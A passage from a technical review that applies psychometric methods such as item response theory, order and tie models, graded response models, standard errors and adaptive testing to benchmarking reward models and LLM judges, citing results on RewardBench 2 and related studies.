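where u_fi is how much easier item i is for family f than for other reward models of the same ability. It is the counterpart of the testlet term, with a group of test-takers in place of a group of items. Psychometricians call a difference of this kind differential item functioning, and they usually look for it between groups such as speakers of different languages.

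Estimating a family term takes many models per family. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and notes that it has not established whether groups this small and dependent can support separate item estimates. Reward models can also be related through either their base model or their training data, since one built on Llama may have the same training data as one built on Gemma. The analyst would then need a family term for each, and enough reward models with different combinations of base model and data to separate the two effects.

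## Judges that depend on order, allow ties or give grades

A scalar reward model gives a triplet the same margin every time, whichever response comes first, but a generative judge's verdict can change between runs or when the responses swap places. The judge may also return a tie, or grade each response separately instead of choosing one. The item models for right-or-wrong rankings need extra terms to describe this behaviour.

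### Adding an order term

Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. The multiplicative model for triplets can take the same kind of term. With a logistic curve, it becomes

P(correct) = logistic( a_m d_i + v_m o ),

where a_m d_i is the judge's ability times the quality gap, as before. The value of o is +1 if the judge sees the chosen response first and −1 if it sees it second. The judge's order preference v_m is positive if it favours whatever comes first. For a judge with an order preference of 1.5, the probabilities are:

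| Ability × quality gap | Chosen response first | Chosen response second | Average | Same judge without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 38% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

On triplets like those in the middle row, measured accuracy would be 92% if the chosen response always came first, and 38%, which is worse than guessing, if it always came second.

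Some judges favour the second response. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated the order preferences of three judges comparing summaries, where negative values mean a preference for the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral at −0.11, GPT-4o-mini was at −0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was at −2.35. Leaving out ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not stick to the same summary in 908 comparisons when the order changed. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one.

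*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that an analyst can separate a judge's order preference from quality because the same pair can appear in either order. But estimating an order preference can reduce accuracy when the judge doesn't have one. With a simulated unbiased judge and a limited number of comparisons, a model with bias terms found 79% of the top items, compared with 86% for the plain Bradley–Terry model.

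### Turning two verdicts into one mark

A benchmark that shows each pair in both orders can average the two marks, which gives half a point to a judge that contradicts itself. Or it can give credit only when both verdicts are right. (JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, uses a version of this stricter rule.)

Suppose judge A gives the same verdict in both orders and is right on 70% of pairs. Judge B is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and contradicts itself on 40%. Averaging accuracy over the two orders gives both judges 70%, while the strict rule, which requires a correct verdict in both orders, gives A 70% and B 50%. A developer who asks once, in random order, can expect 70% accuracy from either judge. If the developer instead asks twice and discards contradictions, B will give a usable verdict on only 60% of pairs, but 83% of those verdicts will be right.

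The strict rule penalises randomness as well as order preference. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a right verdict in the two orders and the runs are independent, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ = (average of p₁ and p₂)² − (half their difference)².

For the judge in the middle row of the table, this is 35%. A judge with the same 65% average and no order preference would get 42%.

The strict rule also means that no single chance floor applies to all judges. A judge that can't tell two responses apart and picks the first with probability p passes with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% if it picks the first and second equally often and 9% if it picks the first 90% of the time. It is better to keep both verdicts in the response matrix and fit the order term.

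### Why averaging does not remove the effect

When results are averaged over both orders, a judge picks each of two equally good responses 50% of the time, but it still looks less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *OSCAR* that if the quality gaps are small, leaving out the order term multiplies the judge's estimated ability by about 1 − D². Here D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. If a judge picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and its estimated ability is about 36% of the true value.

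The formula matches the table above. An order preference of 1.5 gives a D of 0.64, so the formula predicts an estimate of about 60% of true ability. In the table's middle row, the true value is 1, and the average of 65% corresponds to log-odds of 0.62.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 judges that compared chatbots' answers without an answer key. They estimated the judges' order preferences on 594 prompts, then refitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 other prompts, with and without the order term. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the observed and predicted reductions in sensitivity from omitting the order term correlated at 0.99 on a log scale. Including the term raised Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

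They conclude that low estimated sensitivity alone does not show that a judge is unreliable. This is right about the judge's underlying ability, but a developer who uses its uncorrected verdicts still gets the lower accuracy. The correction is also limited when verdicts almost never depend on the responses, because such verdicts contain almost no information about ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments when the same pair appeared in both orders, and its sensitivity estimate was zero even with the order term.

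### Order, prompt template and run as facets

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, adds a term for each testing condition. For a generative judge it could be

P(correct) = logistic( θ_m − b_i − o_k − t_p − r_n ),

where o_k, t_p and r_n are the extra difficulty due to order k, prompt template p and run n. Suppose a judge's ability is one unit above a triplet's difficulty, the template adds 0.5 to the difficulty, and the order adds 0.8 when the chosen response comes second and subtracts 0.8 when it comes first. The judge is then right 79% of the time with the chosen response first and 43% with it second.

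This version gives every judge the same order effect, which is unrealistic given the differences between judges in *BayesJudge*. One solution is to use a common order effect plus a deviation for each judge, as in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026). Template effects probably also need a deviation for each judge, since a wording that helps one judge may hinder another.

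One judge's third run has nothing in common with another judge's third run, so the run terms should be close to zero. A large one suggests that something changed during testing. Repeated runs mainly show how much a judge's verdicts vary. They aren't independent evidence of ability, because a judge that misreads a triplet may misread it every time. The analyst can account for this with a term for each combination of judge and triplet, similar to the testlet term.

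The largest analysis of this kind, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), had 12 judges grade 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English three times each, though one judge became unavailable before the English essays. The model had terms for the essay, the judge, the aspect of writing and the run. On the Portuguese scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, even though all the judges had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Repeating the grading made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

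Strictness also depended on conditions that a leaderboard may not record. Paraphrasing the grading instructions mostly preserved the judges' order from lenient to strict in Portuguese (rank correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56). Strictness changed in all five comparisons between versions of a model, by up to 133 points. An analyst therefore can't assume a correction estimated for one template and model version will work for another.

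### Two models for ties

Let π_c and π_r be the strengths of the chosen and rejected responses in a judge's eyes, so that the logarithm of π_c/π_r is a_m d_i. The model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 is

P(chosen) = π_c / (π_c + κπ_r), P(rejected) = π_r / (κπ_c + π_r),

with a tie taking the remaining probability. The constant κ is at least 1, and larger values mean more ties. Davidson's model of 1970 is

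P(chosen) = π_c / (π_c + π_r + ν√(π_cπ_r)), P(tie) = ν√(π_cπ_r) / (π_c + π_r + ν√(π_cπ_r)),

where ν is zero or more and sets how common ties are. Both reduce to the Bradley–Terry model when ties are impossible.

According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge may not perceive a small difference, so a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Davidson instead wanted to keep Luce's choice rule, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. In his model, the odds of choosing one response over the other therefore stay at π_c to π_r however common ties are.

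With κ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict ties in a third of comparisons between equally good responses, but their predictions differ when one response is better.

| Strength ratio | Model | Chosen | Tie | Rejected | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Rao–Kupper | 60% | 26% | 14% | 81% | 73% |
| 3 to 1 | Davidson | 52% | 30% | 17% | 75% | 67% |
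| 9 to 1 | Rao–Kupper | 82% | 13% | 5% | 94% | 88% |
| 9 to 1 | Davidson | 69% | 23% | 8% | 90% | 81% |

If a judge with the same strengths never declared ties, it would be right 75% and 90% of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how chatbot rankings have often counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. When judges are tested, that rule makes an able but cautious judge look worse than it is. Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model if the pairs have the same quality gap, but it inflates accuracy under Rao and Kupper's model.

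Researchers could test whether Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's better suits a judge by giving the judge two instructions, one that encourages ties and one that discourages them. For pairs of similar difficulty, Davidson's model predicts the same accuracy under both instructions on the pairs not judged ties, while Rao and Kupper's predicts higher accuracy on those pairs when ties are more common.

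Some judges also say how much better one response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such verdicts from people. It used thresholds to divide the reward difference into bands such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with "about equal" in the middle. Rao and Kupper's model is the simplest case, with two thresholds at −log κ and log κ. The trained reward models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

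### False distinctions between equally good responses

Scalar reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, so they nearly always prefer one of two equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They treat scores within a tolerance ε of each other as tied and measure two things:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b ),

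specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good ).

One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork reward model scored the answer "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah" at −19.3, although Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. It scored "Jack Sock", who did not win, at −18.8. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability across eight answers was 83% and its specificity was 25%.

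Even a reward model that ranks every unequal pair correctly can be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the error in each score is uniformly distributed between minus half a step and plus half a step. Errors this small can't reverse a ranking, but they give equally good responses different scores. With a tolerance of ε steps, discriminative ability for neighbouring quality levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)². A tolerance of 0.1 steps gives a discriminative ability of 99.5% and a specificity of 19%. The average of the two peaks at 83%, when the tolerance is two thirds of a step.

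Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. They then cluster responses whose scores are probably close and replace each score with its cluster's rank. They tested this on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered | Standard Ties score, raw → clustered |
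|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Clustering improves the average of the two new measures for every reward model but lowers every standard score. The standard score falls because it gives a weight of 0.6 to ranking all right answers above all wrong ones, and that condition fails if even one right answer shares a cluster with a wrong one. One weakness of the new measures is that they treat all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so a reward model loses specificity for ranking a near miss above nonsense.

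Training results support clustering, with some reservations. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on raw and clustered rewards, with three runs per setting. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant losses in the others. But with only three runs, even a serious failure may not be statistically significant. In one setting with Skywork V2, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one clustered run failed, but the difference was not significant because that run also raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

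### Grades and the graded response model

A judge that grades responses from 1 to 5 needs a model with more than two outcomes. In the graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969, the probability of a grade of at least k is

P(grade ≥ k) = logistic( α(θ − β_k) ).

Here θ is the quality of the response, α is how sharply the judge's grades change with quality, and β_k is the quality above which a grade of k or higher is more likely than not. The thresholds β_k rise with k. The probability of a grade of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of 5.

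It might seem that strictness can't matter for triplets, because a strict judge lowers both grades. But grades are coarse, and a lenient judge may give both responses a 5. Suppose the chosen response has a quality of 1 and the rejected one 0, and two judges both have an α of 2. The moderate judge has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the lenient judge's thresholds are all two units lower. If each judge grades the responses independently, the results are:

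| Judge | Chosen higher | Tie | Rejected higher | Accuracy with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 66% | 23% | 12% | 77% |
| Lenient | 26% | 71% | 4% | 61% |

The judges are equally sensitive to quality, but the lenient one loses 16 points because its grades bunch at the top of the scale. A benchmark could reduce this loss by using a finer grading scale or by having the judge compare the responses directly.

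*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits the graded response model to each of seven judges separately. In this version, θ belongs to the response being graded, and each wording of the judge's prompt has its own α and thresholds. The paper compares the original prompt with versions that have typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The material includes summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images.

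They assessed consistency with two measures. For each prompt version, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same grade. The coefficient of variation of this figure across versions should be at most 0.10. The other measure is marginal reliability,

ρ = (variance of estimated quality) / (variance of estimated quality + average estimation error variance),

which should be at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on every criterion. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the task closest to reward modelling, only Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.03 and 0.86) and GPT-4o (0.08 and 0.84) did. Choi and colleagues report that larger models were more consistent on text, but there were exceptions. On helpfulness, the prompt variation was 0.37 for the larger Qwen3 model and 0.27 for the smaller one.

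More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point scale raised the reliability of grades for natural dialogue from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

To compare judges with people, Choi and colleagues measured the difference in estimated quality between responses with the highest and lowest grades. For helpfulness, this difference was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the judges as for people, which they interpret as lower sensitivity. They also measured how much the judges' distribution of estimated quality differed from the human one. Similar distributions are weak evidence of agreement, because a judge could still give the high grades to different responses. Correlations between individual grades are more direct evidence, and were only 0.2 to 0.5 on text and near zero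 on images.

### Reliability statistics that do not isolate the judge

A reliability coefficient can depend more on the responses than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge gave the wrong verdict on 4.7% of the claims.

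The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which reflects how consistently the claims on a list rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have got about the same low figure. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu also examined two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's decisions were right 93% of the time. The dependability index was 0.60 and the Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimate was 0.81, but even for error-free verdicts they were only 0.54 and 0.78. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. The Livingston–Lewis estimate treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set, so it counts the choice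 of claims as a source of error.

Zhu used the same reasoning to criticise Choi and colleagues for reading a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. If the variance of estimated quality is 0.7 and the error variance is 0.3, reliability is 0.70. If the responses had half the variance in quality, reliability would fall to 0.54, even if the judge made errors of the same size.

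Keyed pairs avoid part of this problem, because the answer key provides the labels that Zhu argues are needed. An analyst can calculate accuracy directly instead of estimating it from the consistency of the verdicts. Zhu recommends comparing each coefficient with its value for error-free verdicts, but this check doesn't work for KR-20 on keyed pairs. A perfect judge would get every pair right, so the marks would have no variance and KR-20 would be undefined.

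A reliability coefficient for a response matrix depends on how much the reward models in it differ, so adding a few very bad ones can raise it without improving any of the items. An overall error rate can also hide which kind of error is more common. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For keyed pairs, reporting accuracy separately for each order of the responses guards against the same problem.

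Repeated runs with the same prompt measure only the randomness of the judge's output. In a pilot, Zhu's judge gave each of 20 answers the same score in both runs, so its reliability was 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 however inaccurate the judge was. Measuring the effect of the prompt requires more than a few different wordings. In 200 simulated studies with three wordings each, the estimated variance due to wording averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183.

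## How precisely a benchmark separates reward models

In the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1, two points ahead of LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a generative judge from Contextual AI. The benchmark uses a sample of possible prompts, and LMUnit might have come first on a different sample. Rerunning the benchmark on the same prompts would not reveal this uncertainty, because a scalar reward model gets the same score each time.

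### Standard errors from published scores

A standard error is the typical distance between a score on one sample of items and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a proportion p of n independent items,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The Skywork model's 66.3% on the 160 precise-instruction items has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 59% to 74%. The overall score is a plain average of six domains, and its standard error is

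SE(average) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆² ) / 6.

| Domain | Skywork score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 3.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 0.8 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 3.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 1.1 |

The Ties figure is approximate, because its score is a weighted combination and not a plain proportion.

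The three small domains (precise instructions, mathematics and Ties) contain a quarter of the prompts but account for 91% of the variance of the average. Adding unlimited items to the other three domains would reduce the overall standard error only from 1.08 to 1.03 points, whereas expanding each small domain to 475 items would reduce it to about 0.65.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. The nine comparisons for each RM-Bench prompt share six responses, so they are not independent, and an analyst should average the marks within each prompt and treat each prompt as one item.

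### Comparing two reward models on the same items

LMUnit's average also has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two reward models had been scored on separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the two-point lead would then run from −1 to 5 points.

But they took the same items. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On n items, let b be the number that only the first reward model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

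difference = (b − c) / n,

SE(difference) = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Items that both models get right or both get wrong affect the standard error of the difference only through n, the number of items. On precise instructions, the published percentages correspond to 106 right answers for Skywork and 87 for LMUnit, a difference of 11.9 points. The standard error can't be calculated from these totals alone, because they don't show how many items both models got right and therefore how many only one got right.

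| Both right | Only Skywork right | Only LMUnit right | Both wrong | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 48 | 29 | 25 | 5.4 points |
| 70 | 36 | 17 | 37 | 4.5 points |
| 80 | 26 | 7 | 47 | 3.5 points |

The first row is roughly what unrelated marks would produce, and pairing does not improve precision there. In the last row, the same lead is more than three standard errors.

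The overall lead of two points exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if the two models' marks within each domain correlate at about 0.54 or more. The published scores aren't enough to check this, but an analyst with the response matrix could easily calculate the correlation.

Comparing many pairs of models on a leaderboard can also produce false positives. The 21 leading models form 210 pairs, so even if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find about ten "significant" differences.

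### Reliability and the spread of the models tested

The previous section applied reliability to a judge's grades, but it can also describe a whole leaderboard. A reward model's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items, and a leaderboard's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Reliability is also the expected correlation between scores on two benchmarks of the same size built in the same way.

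The 21 scores that Malik and colleagues list range from 72.5 to 84.1 and have a variance of 9.7. Their standard errors imply an error variance of about 1.3, so the reliability is about 1 − 1.3/9.7, or 0.87. This estimate is conservative, since part of the error is common to all the models and does not affect their order.

Adding three bad reward models that each score 30 would raise the reliability above 0.99 without making the top two easier to tell apart. Narrowing the field lowers the reliability. The scores of the ten models in 8th to 17th place have a variance of only 0.8, less than the estimated error variance. Picking neighbours on a leaderboard guarantees a narrow spread, so this doesn't prove that the ten are equally good, but it does mean we should put little trust in their order.

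Studies of language models have the same weakness. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues split their items into two sets, ranked 12 language models on each, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders. Their neural network version of item response theory scored 1.00, and several older estimation methods scored 0.97. With 12 models, a τ of 0.97 means the two rankings disagree on one of the 66 pairs of models. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately included four weak models, whose position at the bottom is easy to reproduce.

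### How much information an item provides

Item response models allow a finer calculation, because they show which items reduce the uncertainty about a particular reward model. The quantity is Fisher information. For an item with discrimination a, floor c and no ceiling below 100%, it is

I(θ) = a² (P − c)² (1 − P) / ( (1 − c)² P ),

where P is the probability of a correct ranking at ability θ. If local independence holds, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of an unbiased ability estimate is at least 1/√(total information).

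Where ability equals difficulty, P is halfway between the floor and 1, and the formula reduces to (a²/4)(1 − c)/(1 + c).

| Floor | Chance of a correct ranking | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25a² |
| 1/4 (best-of-four) | 62.5% | 0.15a² |
| 1/2 (pair) | 75% | 0.083a² |

A pair yields a third as much information as an item that can't be answered correctly by guessing, because many correct answers to a pair are lucky guesses. A best-of-four item yields 1.8 times as much information as a pair (0.15 versus 0.083). With a discrimination of 1, a hundred matched pairs could estimate ability with a standard error of 0.35 at best, and a hundred matched best-of-four items with one of 0.26.

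The exchange rate of 1.8 assumes that both formats have equal discrimination and difficulty. It also changes with ability, approaching 3 for very weak reward models and 1.5 for very strong ones. In practice, adding two wrong responses to a pair makes it harder. The normal-noise model from the third section allows for this by holding the quality gap fixed. Its rates are similar, at 1.5 pairs when the chosen response leads by one standard deviation of noise and 1.9 when it leads by two.

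A best-of-four item requires four scored responses, while the 1.8 pairs that provide the same information require 3.6, so pairs provide about 11% more information per response. Best-of-four items need fewer prompts for the same information, which matters when good unseen prompts are scarce. They also more closely resemble best-of-N sampling, but the benchmark's makers must make sure that three responses are wrong instead of one.

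Differences in discrimination can matter more than the choice of format, since information grows with the square of discrimination. Land and Bikel estimated one discrimination for each subset of their benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, the values were 3.6 for Factuality, 5.8 for Safety, 8.6 for mathematics, 9.8 for precise instructions and 9.9 for Focus. Taken at face value, a well-matched item on precise instructions gives about as much information as seven on Factuality. However, the fit used a single ability for all subsets, so a low value may mean that Factuality measures something different rather than that its items are poor. The estimates also don't support RewardBench 2's choice to weight precise instructions three times as heavily as Focus, since the two discriminate almost equally.

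Some items provide no information about the models tested. Land and Bikel had to drop 20% of their RewardBench items before fitting, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. They dropped 1% in RewardBench 2.

### Short and adaptive tests

If items differ this much, a test can drop most of them and lose little. A fixed short test keeps the items that are most informative over the expected range of abilities and gives the same ones to everybody. An adaptive test chooses as it goes:

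1. Start with a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability.
2. Give the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate from the mark, and repeat until the standard error is small enough.

For a reward model with an ability of 2, a pair with a difficulty of 2 provides nearly ten times as much information as a pair with a difficulty of −2, if both discriminations are 1. The most informative pair is one that the model has about an 81% chance of getting right. Without a floor, that figure would be 50%, but an adaptive test that aimed for 50% on pairs would pick ones that are much too hard.

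*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. Three fixed 25-item tests measured three broad abilities, with errors of about 5% of a standard deviation relative to the full set. On several single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. They also reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1–3% of the cost.

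Rivera and colleagues also found 41 pairs of language models that a 40-item test could not separate, even though the median pair disagreed on 1,052 items. A short test can therefore establish that two models have about the same ability without showing that they behave alike.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that ability estimates still differ among models whose ordinary scores are close to the maximum. On one set of harmful prompts, 67 of 77 language models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates have large standard errors, however, because most items are far too easy for those models to provide much information about their ability.

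Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's expected information by its expected token count, because some items in their collection used 60 times as many tokens as others. With this change, predicting accuracy on unseen tasks to within 7 percentage points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

None of these three studies tests reward models. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* comes closer to the subject. It uses an item response model to reduce the amount of judging during reinforcement learning, but it produces rewards and does not rank reward models. Stanford's data on 188 reward models would be enough to try a short version of RewardBench 2. The benefit would be greatest for generative judges that write long critiques, because a scalar reward model can score the whole benchmark with little compute and the answer key, which is the expensive part, already exists. A short test would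 not separate models with scores as close as those of Skywork and LMUnit, because separating them takes a larger number of informative items.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

One adaptive test does use reward models as test-takers, though it selects pairs by disagreement instead of information. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, had ten reward models score five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled each model's scores to between 0 and 1. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' score margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each of the 450 selections, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking of the reward models. Only the selected pairs are judged, so the pool of prompts can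 grow without requiring more judgments.

The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude 91.6% of the time, and RewardBench 2's leader came last, at 24.9%. When two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them matches Claude's verdict. The ten rates therefore average 50% however good the models are, so they are not accuracies in the usual sense.

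Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the Skywork V2 model. Land and Bikel's finding that it matches wrong answer keys unusually often is consistent with this. But the rescaling could also explain the reversal. It depends on each model's highest and lowest scores, so a few extreme scores will shrink all of a model's other margins. Most of the selected pairs will then be ones where that model's opponent has an especially large margin, which is where the opponent is most likely to be right. The verdicts also come from one language model. Repeating the selection with ranks instead of rescaled scores would show how much of the reversal remains.

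### Reward Auditor's paired tests

Researchers can also use pairing to compare a reward model with itself. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered the RM-Bench triplets and measured the effect on 26 reward models. Five of the alterations change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

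For each triplet, they convert the margin into a confidence, logistic(margin), before and after the alteration. If typing errors reduce a margin from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. The mark stays at 1, so accuracy would miss the change. From the drops across N triplets they calculate

effect size = (mean drop) / (standard deviation of drops), t = effect size × √N.

To test whether chance could explain a given t, Zang and colleagues assume that without a systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise of the same size. They flip the signs of the drops at random in each of B rounds and count the rounds, c, in which the resulting t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Ten alterations and 26 reward models make 260 tests, which would produce about 13 false alarms at the 5% level if no alteration had any effect. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg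 procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects.

The paper counts 21 of the 26 reward models as failing on the chat items, though its table marks at least one significant drop for 22. Synonyms and translation caused the largest drops. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, their effect sizes were 0.45 and 0.55, while longer or more heavily formatted responses raised the model's confidence. Results were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

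A drop of 0.11 is marked significant for Qwen3-8B, but a drop of 0.19 is not for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, perhaps because the procedure sets a different threshold for each test. An unmarked drop is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Confidence also depends on the arbitrary unit of the rewards, so doubling all of a reward model's scores could change the effect size. The tests are most convincing when they compare one reward model before and after an alteration, and less so for ranking different models by robustness.

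### The case for publishing item-level results

Paired differences, item information and short tests all require the response matrix, which most leaderboards reduce to a few averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely publish each item, the test conditions, the responses and the scores. Its repository, OpenEval, contains over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

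*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a common scale using average scores, because many of them lacked item-level data. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

Reward model data are still a small part of the available response data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* has 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks, but it classifies only four of them as reward modelling and ten as preference. Land and Bikel have released the individual responses and justifications of their 114 models, so others can repeat the search for wrong keys as stronger models become available.

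The main objections to publishing per-item results, the extra work and the risk that developers will train on published items, are not strong for reward models. The results of 188 reward models on 1,824 items are about 343,000 ones and zeros. That is a small file, and evaluators have already produced it to calculate the averages. They can publish it with item numbers and keep the text private, which is enough for paired comparisons and for fitting a measurement model. Checking a suspicious answer key still requires the text, so if the items are secret, someone with access has to do the checking.

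## Whether the score predicts usefulness

A benchmark can rank reward models precisely and still be a poor guide to which one a developer should use. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later performance. It is part of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

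A reward model's evaluation score is meant to predict the quality of the responses that the model picks in best-of-N sampling and the quality of the policy after RLHF. Best-of-N sampling takes much less compute to study, because researchers can generate the responses once and have every reward model score them. RLHF takes a separate training run for each reward model, and each of the 17 runs by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs. The evidence on RLHF therefore comes from few reward models.

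### Picking the best of several responses

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt. The prompts came from seven established tests of skills including mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their choices. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality predicted that quality best. The mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly requires the skills they measure.

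The responses all came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Ai2's Tulu 3 trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger language models, but these got so many answers right that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak language model, for which that choice makes a large difference.

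An earlier experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, covered both best-of-N sampling and training. Nobody can measure true human preference directly, so they let a reward model stand in for it. They trained ten reward models, each on data with a different share of the labels reversed. Each took a turn as the "truth" while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they measured the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench and

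share of possible gain = (Q_substitute − Q_start) / (Q_truth − Q_start).

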